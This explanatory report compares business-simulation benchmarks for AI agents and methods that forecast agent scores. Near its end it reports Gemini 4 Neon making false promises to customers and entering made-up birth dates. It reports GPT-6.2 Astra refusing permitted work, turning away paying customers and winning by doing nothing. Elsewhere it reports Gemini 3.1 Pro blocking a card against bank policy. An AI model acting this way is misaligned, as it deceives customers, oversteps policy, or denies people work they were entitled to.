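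Each day, the company's cash changes by this amount:

subscription payments + income from ads inside the product − server capacity − computing that customers use − support − product development − advertising and sales leads − research

The last item covers both market research and projects to improve the product. Most costs arise daily, but customers pay only once a month, so a company can go bankrupt by growing too fast. If it costs $30 to win a customer who pays $12 a month and costs $2 a month to serve, the company needs three payments to recover its money. An agent that won 30,000 such customers at once would spend $900,000 of its $1 million before earning anything back.

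Short-term results can therefore be misleading. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 but reached $12.6 million by the end. In Vending-Bench 2, where an agent can resell its first stock within days, the same model's balance grew fairly steadily after some early ups and downs.

Large firms negotiate instead of paying the list price. A firm's reservation price depends on how good it thinks the product is, so an agent that develops the product well also improves its bargaining position. If the agent asks too much, the firm makes a low counter-offer and raises it in each later round:

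counter-offer after r further rounds = limit − γʳ × (limit − first counter-offer)

With a limit of $40 per user, a first counter-offer of $20 and a γ of 0.8, the firm would next offer $24 and then $27.20. Waiting brings better offers, but each reply takes time and the firm eventually stops responding. As in TERMS-Bench, the agent's arguments make no difference.

Competitors improve their products from time to time, which raises the quality customers expect. The size of each increase is partly random, but if the agent has made large general improvements, a competitor may copy 20 to 50 percent of them. For example, if the agent had raised quality by 10 points, expectations could rise by 2 to 5. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy.

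Fixed rules decide almost all of these outcomes, which avoids Vending-Bench's problem of suppliers that believe false promises. One exception is the agent's social media posts, whose effect on sales depends on a judgment of how each customer group would react.

### Results in July 2026

The July 2026 version of the study tested 16 models in three runs each. Only three models ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. Claude Fable 5 made the most, with $12.6 million, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

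All 16 did worse than a simple program that uses no language model and finished with $15.8 million. The program never changes its prices and sells to one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It also adjusts server capacity to recent use. It doesn't negotiate with large firms, offer discounts, do market research or read social media.

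This comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program and reported the best, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's random events) as in the models' runs. The program also buys ads in the channel that works best for its customers, according to a table that the agents can't see. An agent has to spend money to find out which channel that is. The result shows only that this market offered a simple way to make $15.8 million and that no model made as much, not that a simple program would beat language models in an unfamiliar market.

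It does show that an agent could beat every model in the July results without negotiating. Bargaining would matter more to an agent with a more ambitious strategy. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion, with large firms providing 71 percent of the revenue. They reached this rough figure by assuming that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups, then cutting the total by about half to allow for delays and lost deals.

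### What the best run hides

Chen and colleagues rank each model by its best run, meaning the one with the highest final balance or, if every run went bankrupt, the one that lasted longest. This rule greatly helps GPT-5.6 Sol, which made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two, for an average of about $3.8 million.

An earlier edition of the study, with ten models, shows how much the choice of measure matters. These are the five that avoided bankruptcy at least once:

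| Model | Best final balance | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27,776,973 | 0 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21,297,707 | 2 | 334 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $389,959 | 0 | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $98,050 | 1 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $69,766 | 2 | 282 |

GPT-5.5 ranked second on its best run but fourth on average survival. Claude Opus 4.7 lost more than $600,000 even in its best run, but it never went bankrupt. An investor in many start-ups might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, since one big success can pay for several failures.

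Reporting the best run is useful because it shows what a model can do. But a buyer who wants to predict the result of a single run needs the average and the bankruptcy rate. Three runs give only a rough estimate of either, and a precise one would be expensive, since the best runs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cost about $200 each.

A score based only on cash also ignores whether the company still has customers. In its best run in the earlier edition, Opus 4.8 built up a large reserve, cut its spending and lost all its customers partway through. GPT-5.5 ended with less money but kept its customers. A buyer might have paid more for GPT-5.5's company because it was still a working business.

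### Why the June and July results differ

Results reported in June were much higher. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* covered a version with 14 models, three of which beat the simple program.

| Agent | Best run, June | Best run, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | Above $1 million, below Fable 5 |
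| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,260 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not listed | $11.3 million |
| Simple program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

Chen and colleagues don't seem to have explained the change. Luck is one of several possible reasons. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of its three June runs. If its chance of success in each run was one in three, three new runs would all fail about 30 percent of the time. Ranking models by their best run also favours lucky ones, so the June leaders were likely to do somewhat worse in a repeat. But all three leaders fell by more than half, which makes luck alone a less convincing explanation.

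The way the models ran may have changed too. According to The Decoder, one of Fable 5's June runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. The $47.15 million therefore came partly from Opus 4.8's work.

The simulator's rules may also have changed. Chen and colleagues describe two different effects of setting a usage limit below what a customer needs. In one of their equations, the shortfall subtracts a limited amount from the quality the customer perceives. In the July version's main description, the shortfall scales down all of that quality. Plans with very low limits save on computing costs, but they would have become harder to profit from if the second rule replaced the first.

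The simple program's score didn't change, so unless Chen and colleagues reused the earlier figure, any change in the rules must have been in a part of the simulator that doesn't affect the program, such as negotiation or discounts. A stricter rule for low usage limits would also leave the score unchanged if the program's own limits were high enough.

Whatever the reason, the June and July results are not comparable, and a buyer would have chosen a different model depending on which set they used. In June, GPT-5.5's best run made about 55 times as much as Claude Opus 4.7's, but in July, Opus 4.7 finished ahead.

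### Whether particular skills explain success

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out which skills distinguish the successful agents. They measured four things during the runs:

- To test whether agents uncover hidden information, they measured how much of the advertising budget for each customer group went to the channel that worked best. With five channels, random choice would give 20 percent, and most models did worse than that.
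- To test foresight, they asked the agents each week to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and measured the error over the first four weeks.
- For adaptation, they counted the days between a competitor's first improvement and the first appearance of the word "competitor" in the agent's files.
- For planning, they counted how often the agent used the word "if" in its memos.

In June, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat the other models' average on all four. They also spent almost 90 percent of their development budgets on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 10 percent for Kimi K2.6 and 43 percent for the rest. This suits the simulator, where competitors copy such improvements more slowly.

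The agents' programs also suggest skill. On day 77, Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulation of the company to forecast its cash in disastrous, average and optimistic scenarios. GPT-5.5 searched its past negotiations to work out what firms would pay. It found that it had lost 403 of 413 prospects in one group after offering them a plan at about $40 per user.

But this is weak evidence that testing these skills separately would predict an agent's success. The July comparison covers only five models, and all the measurements come from the same runs as the balances they are meant to explain. Success could therefore be improving the measures, rather than the skills causing the success. For example, an agent whose company is growing may write "if" more often because it has more options to plan for. Some of the measures are also crude. An agent would seem slow to adapt if it wrote "rival" instead of "competitor",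 and quick if it mentioned competitors in every memo.

GPT-5.5's results are another reason for doubt. Given its four good measurements in June, a buyer would have expected it to do well in July, but its best run that month ended with $33,260. Either it used these skills less in the July runs or they weren't enough to do well. A better test would measure each skill in a separate exercise, such as finding the best advertising channel in invented sales records, and then use the results to forecast the final balances of models that weren't used to fit the forecast.

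### Weaker competitors and a shorter run

Chen and colleagues also changed parts of the simulation to see what made it hard. They reduced the share of the agent's improvements that competitors could copy, then stopped competitors from reacting to the agent, and finally removed the competitors. The task became substantially easier with weaker competitors and much easier with none. An agent's balance therefore depends heavily on how strong the researchers made the competitors, and a model that does well in a market with little competition may not do well in a more competitive one.

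They also shortened the run to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash by the end. In the results The Decoder reported in June, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are bad at coordinating their decisions even over a short period. That seems plausible, because an agent could probably have kept most of its $1 million by spending very little. But customers pay monthly, so each would make only one or two payments in 50 days, and even a well-run company might not have recovered its costs.

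### How much the harness matters

For most runs, Chen and colleagues used a simple harness that lets the agent run commands and edit files. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the model's context except for the instructions and a memory file that the agent writes, so the agent can permanently lose anything it leaves out of that file. The researchers built this harness because two existing open-source ones, OpenCode and Pi, didn't reliably manage the record of such long runs.

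Chen and colleagues then tried the model developers' own coding harnesses. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the simple harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex, and both took fewer turns per simulated day. An earlier version of the experiment gave the same results with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that the coding harnesses' standing instructions, written for software engineering, discouraged the agents from doing more.

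The consistency across four models is fairly persuasive, but the results vary so much that measuring the size of the effect would take many runs. Taking more turns also isn't enough. In the earlier edition, GLM 5.1 took 51.5 turns a week and went bankrupt every time, while Opus 4.8 took 10.8 and made the most money. The number of turns may matter for a given model but not be a good way to compare models.

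A developer's own harness can also help its model a great deal. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in a neutral harness and 99.9 percent in OpenAI's own. So a buyer can't assume that the developer's harness is the best or the worst choice for a new kind of task.

In a real business, the harness can include other agents. When a shop run by a single Claude agent did badly financially, Anthropic gave the agent reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering goods, and added a second agent as its manager. Changes like these can make up for a model's weaknesses, so a test of the model alone might underestimate how well the whole system performs, just as *EcoGym*'s standard results underestimated what Gemini 3 Pro could earn with a better memory.

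### Comparing the ranking with other tests

Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench both score an agent by its final cash, so they might rank models similarly. Four models in Andon Labs' September top ten for Vending-Bench 2 also appear in the July version of CEO-Bench. Claude Fable 5 is not in that top ten, but Chen and colleagues cite a Vending-Bench 2 balance of about $5,700 for it.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average balance | Order in Vending-Bench 2 | Order in CEO-Bench, by best run |
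|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | 5 | 1 |

Without Fable 5, the rank correlation between CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 is 0.8, which is weak evidence with only four models. Including Fable 5 lowers it to −0.1. Adding Claude Opus 4.8 would make it more negative, because that model ranked in the top three on CEO-Bench but outside the top ten on Vending-Bench 2. In the June results, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished in the reverse of their Vending-Bench 2 order, though three models would do that by chance one time in six.

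A single model can change the correlation from 0.8 to −0.1, so the correlation is weak evidence either way about whether the two tests rank models similarly. The Vending-Bench 2 order is also uncertain, since the first four models in the table are only about $800 to $1,300 apart and each average has a margin of error of more than $1,000. Vending-Bench 2 averages five runs, which favours consistent agents, while CEO-Bench takes the best of three, which favours agents that occasionally do very well.

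If the disagreement is real, programming may be part of the reason. Agents in CEO-Bench analyse a database and write their own forecasting tools, while those in Vending-Bench 2 mostly send e-mails and move stock. Petersson was surprised that two models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, did badly at vending, and both did well in CEO-Bench. Attitudes to risk may also matter. Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks in CEO-Bench by repeatedly cutting its spending, which kept the company in business but prevented it from growing. That caution might do less harm in a vending business, which can grow without months of investment.

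Bargaining scores are no better at predicting CEO-Bench results. Six models appear in both TERMS-Bench and the ten-model edition of CEO-Bench, and their share of the surplus has a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with both their CEO-Bench order and their average days survived. Of the six, GLM-5.1 won the largest share of the surplus but went bankrupt in all three runs, and Grok 4.20, which was best at working out its counterpart's hidden type, never lasted more than 37 days. With only six models, the true correlation could still be strongly positive. But it could also be weak, because agents in CEO-Bench could choose how much to negotiate, and most of those that went bankrupt did so within a year, when a good price from a large firm may have mattered less than spending no more than the company could afford.

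## Studies that predict agent scores from separate tests

The rank correlations in earlier sections are based on whichever models appeared in both of two published tables. Some researchers have tested prediction more directly by fitting a rule to one set of models and using it to forecast other models' scores. Their forecasts were fairly accurate for coding and general-assistant tasks, but much less accurate for customer service at a simulated bank. None of these studies forecast scores for negotiation, finding security vulnerabilities or running a simulated business.

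### PACE: 100 cheap questions instead of an agent benchmark

Song and colleagues tried to forecast models' scores on four agent benchmarks without running them. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and other tools. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems to fix, and SWE-bench Multimodal has 102 whose reports include images. SWT-Bench has 430 bug reports, and for each one the agent writes a test that exposes the bug. Running one task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs between $0.38 and $1.89.

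The forecasts use questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics, planning, following instructions, writing short programs and interpreting images. With the same model, these questions cost between 0.4 and 12 cents each. The method, called PACE, has five steps:

1. Run 14 models on a pool of 44,238 questions, and look up their scores on the agent benchmark.
2. Set one model aside. For each question, calculate the rank correlation between the other 13 models' results on it and their agent scores. A question is relevant if this correlation is far from zero in either direction.
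3. Draw up two lists with 100 questions in all. One contains the most relevant questions. The other also favours questions that account for much of the overall pattern of which models get which questions right.
4. Compress the answers on each list into a few numbers per model, and fit a linear regression from these numbers to the 13 agent scores.
5. Forecast the remaining model's score with a weighted average of the two regressions.

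Song and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 5 until they had a forecast for every model. They fit a second regression on the differences between two models' answers to predict which of the two would do better.

| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
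| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

These are good results for a test that costs less than 1 percent as much as the real one. Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 400 reduced the average error only slightly, from 4.0 points to 3.3.

The smallest error, on SWE-bench Verified, goes with the lowest rank correlation, probably because the models' scores on that benchmark are close together. Q² would correct for this, but Song and colleagues don't report it. Their ordinary (Pearson) correlations do limit how high it could be. If forecasts and scores have a correlation of r, and each of 14 models is left out in turn, then

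Q² ≤ 1 − (13/14)² × (1 − r²)

For SWE-bench Verified, r is 0.61, so Q² is at most about 0.46. For the other three benchmarks, Q² is at most 0.66 to 0.69.

Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard method that chooses questions and weights in one step, but it overfitted much more than PACE did. Lasso's average error rose from 0.5 points on the models it was fitted to to 5.7 points on left-out models, and its rank correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.46. PACE's error rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

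PACE sometimes selects surprising questions. Agents in SWE-bench Verified fix problems described in text, but of the 100 questions selected to predict their scores, 34 came from a test about web pages shown as images and 29 from a set of visual puzzles. Song and colleagues suggest that most of the 14 models can already handle the coding questions, so those questions don't distinguish between the models, while the visual ones do.

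A question can therefore help forecast an agent's score without testing a skill the agent needs. This does no harm when a buyer is ranking existing models. But a developer who knew the questions could train a model on visual puzzles and raise its forecast score without making it better at fixing software. Song and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private or replacing them regularly.

The larger limitation for a buyer is that PACE can't forecast results on a kind of job no model has tried, because it uses scores from models that have already done the job to identify which questions matter. Its forecasts may also be worse for a model very unlike the original 14, or in a harness other than OpenHands, which was used for all the agent scores.

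Song and colleagues allowed for luck in the agent scores by repeatedly drawing random samples of each benchmark's tasks and fitting the regression to all the resulting averages. Without this step, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39. A researcher could try PACE on Vending-Bench 2, because Andon Labs has published balances for 63 models, but luck would probably be a bigger problem there. Each balance is an average of five runs, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks to sample from.

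### Seven ability scores and a simulated bank

Guo and colleagues tested forecasts for a job closer to running a business: serving customers of a simulated bank. They analysed 1,451 runs by agents based on 15 models. Another language model plays the customer, who might want to block a stolen card or raise a withdrawal limit. The agent has to check the customer's identity, ask for confirmation where necessary and follow the bank's policy.

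The predictors are seven scores from existing tests, which the researchers chose to represent these abilities:

- understanding a task over a long conversation
- finding the relevant passages in a long text
- knowledge
- combining information from long documents
- reasoning
- judging whether its own answers are right
- following rules about the form of an answer.

Guo and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses the weights on the seven scores to minimise

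sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared weights

The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the rule less likely to fit noise. Overfitting is a risk here because holding out a whole model family leaves only 12 to 14 models to estimate seven weights. The main results use α = 10.

The researchers also measured how the agents behaved at the bank. A language model judged the record of each run without being shown which model had produced it or how well the run had gone. The researchers used these judgments to give each agent seven more scores, for interpreting the customer's goal, keeping track of the situation, planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors and stopping at the right time.

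The table shows how well each set of scores predicted the agents' average reward at the bank, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Predictors | Rank correlation | Average error | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of the other families) | none | 8.5 | 0 |
| Seven test scores | 0.42 | 6.9 | 0.38 |
| Seven behaviour scores | 0.69 | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| All fourteen | 0.78 | 4.6 | 0.73 |

The separate tests were somewhat useful for predicting agent scores, but the rank correlation of 0.42 is based on only 15 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8.

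The figures for the tests may also look slightly better than they should, because Guo and colleagues chose α = 10 after trying several values on the same 15 models. In a stricter check, they chose α separately for each left-out family, using only the other families. The average error with the seven tests rose to 7.8 points, not much better than the 8.5 of the lazy guess.

Adding the behaviour scores improves the results greatly, but a buyer can't use them to forecast the reward, because they come from the same runs as the rewards. A buyer would have to put the agent to work at the bank to get them, and could then look at the reward itself. The behaviour scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know why an agent failed.

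A low score on one kind of behaviour doesn't prove that correcting that behaviour would help. In a separate experiment, the researchers restarted some runs after correcting or damaging a single step. The average effect on the final reward was zero in 12 of 17 groups of cases.

### The size of individual misses

Guo and colleagues also used the seven tests to forecast each model's overall behaviour score. The forecasts were off by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the baseline guess, but some were off by much more. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

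| Model | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 54.8 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3 | 65.1 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 72.8 | +6.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.2 | 62.8 | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.7 | 70.7 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.3 | 68.9 | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7 | 56.0 | −5.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.4 | 49.9 | −4.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest forecast of the 15 models but the second-lowest actual score. Claude Fable 5 ranked 11th by forecast and second by actual score.

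For this overall score, Q² was 0.37 but the rank correlation was only 0.17. Most of the discrepancy comes from one model, MiniMax M3, which was far behind the others on two of the seven tests and also behaved worst at the bank. Predicting its low score removed a lot of squared error. If its errors are left out of both sums in the formula, Q² for the other 14 models is only about 0.13, so the tests did little to separate them.

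Guo and colleagues divided the bank's tasks into two groups and repeated the analysis in each. Models that scored above their forecasts in one group mostly did so in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This suggests that the misses come less from luck than from lasting differences between models that the seven tests don't measure.

Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes suggest what these differences might be. The researchers restarted it three times from the same point in a conversation about a stolen card, and each time it permanently blocked the card without the required verification. It did the same in three more attempts with an added instruction to check the requirements before acting. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 did not make this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores high on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but in those tests a model only gives answers and has no opportunity to do something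 that a firm's policy forbids.

Names of abilities can also be misleading. The test of following rules about the form of an answer had a correlation of −0.75 with recovering from errors at the bank. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the two lowest scores on the test and the two highest for error recovery. Without Anthropic's models, the correlation was weaker, at −0.42. These results don't show that worse instruction-following makes an agent better at fixing its mistakes, but a buyer who used the test to look for a careful agent might have rejected the two agents that recovered best.

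### Why the two studies reached different results

PACE's average rank correlation of 0.81 is almost twice the 0.42 that Guo and colleagues got from their seven tests. At least three things could explain the difference.

PACE searches tens of thousands of questions for those that best match the target, while Guo and colleagues fixed their seven tests in advance. The selection method alone can make a big difference. On PACE's data, Lasso achieved a rank correlation of 0.46, while a version of ridge regression reached 0.76.

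Song and colleagues also left out one model at a time instead of a whole family, which usually makes forecasting easier. For 11 of their 14 models, the fitting data still included at least one other model from the same developer. When they forecast Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they had fitted the rule to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The target tasks also differ. Three of PACE's four targets are software tasks with a clear result, and several of its source benchmarks test programming. The bank's agents have to follow policies while dealing with a customer, and the seven tests hardly cover this.

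The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Rerunning PACE with whole families left out would be an easy way to learn more, because the scores already exist.

A buyer who has a few published scores for bargaining, security and planning is in much the same position as Guo and colleagues. The tests are fixed, nobody chose them to match the job, and they leave out much of what the job involves. The 0.42 is therefore probably a better guide to what the buyer can expect. Something like 0.81 might be possible if somebody designed a set of questions for a particular job and already had many models' results on it.

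### Scoring the model, the harness and the task separately

PACE and the bank study forecast a model's average over a whole benchmark. Ge and colleagues forecast whether an agent will succeed at a single coding task. Their formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty))

Suppose a model has an ability of 1, its harness adds 0.5, and the task has a difficulty of 1. Ability plus harness minus difficulty is 0.5, which gives a 62 percent chance of success. If the difficulty is 3 instead, the chance falls to 18 percent.

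Researchers can estimate these numbers from several leaderboards together if some models or harnesses appear on more than one. They can then predict how a known model will score in a known harness when nobody has tested the two together.

Ge and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The upper limit in the table comes from a similar model fitted to all the results, including the ones it was used to forecast.

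| What the rule had not seen | Benchmark | Simple guess | Forecast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The pairing of model and harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| The whole benchmark | GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The forecasts for new pairings are very accurate, but much of that accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are easy. The simple guess in those rows uses only each task's past success rate, with no information about the agent, and still scores about 0.85.

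A completely new benchmark has no past success rates, so Ge and colleagues had a language model rate each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and estimated its difficulty from the ratings. These forecasts beat the simple guess but fell far short of the upper limit, even though all four benchmarks involve programming or working at a computer terminal. A bargaining test and a simulated shop have much less in common, so forecasts from the first to the second would probably be worse.

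The method would also need changes before it could forecast a shop's balance, because it works only for tasks scored pass or fail. It also rates difficulty partly from a task's correct solution and automatic checks, and a simulated business has no single correct solution. The method can't forecast scores for a completely new model or harness either.

Forecasting can still save money when a buyer is willing to run part of a benchmark. Before a new pairing had attempted any tasks, the forecast of its ability was about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks. Ge and colleagues then improved the forecast by giving the agent tasks it seemed about equally likely to pass or fail, since those results are the most informative. After about 40 tasks, the initial forecast no longer made much difference.

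A single ability number can't show that an agent is good at one thing and bad at another. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) introduced ADeLe, which uses several scales instead. As Guo and colleagues describe it, ADeLe rates a task's demands and a model's abilities on the same scales, and uses the ratings to predict whether the model will succeed at the task.

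As an invented example, suppose a supplier negotiation requires level 3 in planning and level 4 in understanding the other party. A model with level 5 in planning and level 2 in understanding the other party would probably fail because it is too weak at the second skill. Comparing averages would hide this weakness, since the model and the task both average 3.5.

Unlike PACE, an approach like ADeLe could in principle help with a job that no model has tried, because a researcher can rate the job's demands without any earlier results. But Guo and colleagues' comparison of related work does not list ADeLe among the methods tested on tasks with several turns of interaction. A year of running a shop would be a hard case for it, because the demands depend on what the agent has already done, such as whether it has let its stock run out.

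### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A buyer may not need a special forecast if a general score works almost as well. The best-known general score is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks in a June 2026 description by Epoch AI. It assumes that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

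Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 160 should then score 50 percent, one at 165 should score 73 percent and one at 170 should score 88 percent. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, all three would score more than 99 percent, so the results would hardly distinguish them.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link those benchmarks, so Epoch AI can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

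Epoch AI scores models on an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

A lead of 2 points is also small enough to disappear when the index is updated. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra. By late October, Claude Fable 5.1 had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score can change because of new results, even results for other models. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

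The index's main weakness for a buyer with a particular job in mind is that it gives each model a single capability score for all tasks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Benchmark scores must also fall between 0 and 1, so a balance in dollars would have to be converted before it could be included.

### What the sub-scores add

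Sub-scores for mathematics and software engineering address part of this problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, but re-estimates each model's capability using only benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall.

The sub-scores show only how models compare within a field. Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software. A sub-score can also be based on as few as two benchmarks.

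According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 in software engineering and 170 in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. A software company choosing between them would therefore have had some reason to prefer Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

It is less clear which score a shop owner should use, since neither sub-score covers skills like bargaining or stock-keeping. The overall index correctly ranked Astra above Fable 5.1, which earned far less in Vending-Bench 2, while the software sub-score ranked Astra below it. But the overall index also ranked Fable 5.1 above GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162 on the index, even though Sol finished with about $4,200 more than Fable 5.1 in the simulated shop.

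In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report, but it was only 12th in Vending-Bench 2. High scores don't guarantee good results in an office either, since the two models at the top of the index both fell short of the standard for employees in a trial by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

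The general index contains almost no security tests, so Epoch AI added 34 and re-estimated the difficulties to produce a separate security sub-score, which can be used to compare models across many security benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that, by this measure, the best open-weight model in October matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

However, combining so many security tests into one score would hide differences between agents that could matter to a shop owner. In EVMbench, for example, detection scores did not predict exploit scores.

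### Testing whether a bargaining score adds anything

To test whether a bargaining score adds useful information to the index, a researcher could forecast Vending-Bench 2 balances from the index alone, then from the index and the bargaining score together, leaving out one model family at a time. A higher Q² in the second forecast would show that it does. The same test would work for a security score, but only if security affected the balance in the simulated business.

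The main obstacle is that few models have both kinds of score. Only three of the September top ten in Vending-Bench 2 also had results in TERMS-Bench. If bargaining score and balance had a correlation of 0.5 among models with the same index score, a study would need about 30 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level. For a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 86, more than the 63 models on the September leaderboard.

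## Trials with real money and real work

All the forecasts so far have been about performance on another benchmark. A shop owner would rather know how an agent does with real customers and a real bank account, and a few companies have now tried this. Their trials are small, but they clearly differ from simulated shops, where customers turn up from the first day and a formula decides how many of them buy. A new business on the open internet starts with no customers, and most of the agents failed to find any.

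### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, with $1,000 per business. According to Faisal, the agents had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They were not allowed to make unsolicited contact with strangers.

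After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. The table combines Andon Labs' figures for each business with the revenue Faisal reports. Spending is the loss plus the revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
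| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Most of Fable's revenue came from two businesses, one selling builders the energy-code reports they need for permits and the other selling same-day funeral programmes. The funeral business took in $338 from two sales, more than any of the other 14, but it spent about $840 and so had the largest loss, $503.

All 12 sales came through Google Ads, where Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases. Faisal gives about 4 percent as typical for businesses run by people. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced 26 sales at the human rate. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap, but the human figure may come from established firms with reviews and a known name. At Fable's average of $63 a sale, 26 sales would have brought in about $1,650, so Fable would have nearly broken even before the cost of running the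 model, which Andon Labs did not publish.

The other two models failed in different ways. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. It also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Neon completed tasks that the others tried to pass to a person, but it promised customers things it did not yet have. It also twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

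None of this would have shown up in a bargaining or security score, or in most simulated businesses, where an agent never has to open an account, agree to a contract or convince a stranger that a three-day-old website is genuine. The Epoch Capabilities Index rates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equally, but Fable spent nearly four times as much as Astra and made 11 more sales.

### Why the least active agent won

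Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. An agent that did nothing would have lost no money and beaten all three models. Astra seems to have worked this out, since Faisal quotes Andon Labs as crediting the win to "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy."

That was a sensible strategy under this scoring rule. Fable earned back 41 cents for every dollar it spent, and Neon earned back 9 cents. When spending earns back less than it costs before the deadline, the agent that spends least wins, even if the others have started something that would pay off later.

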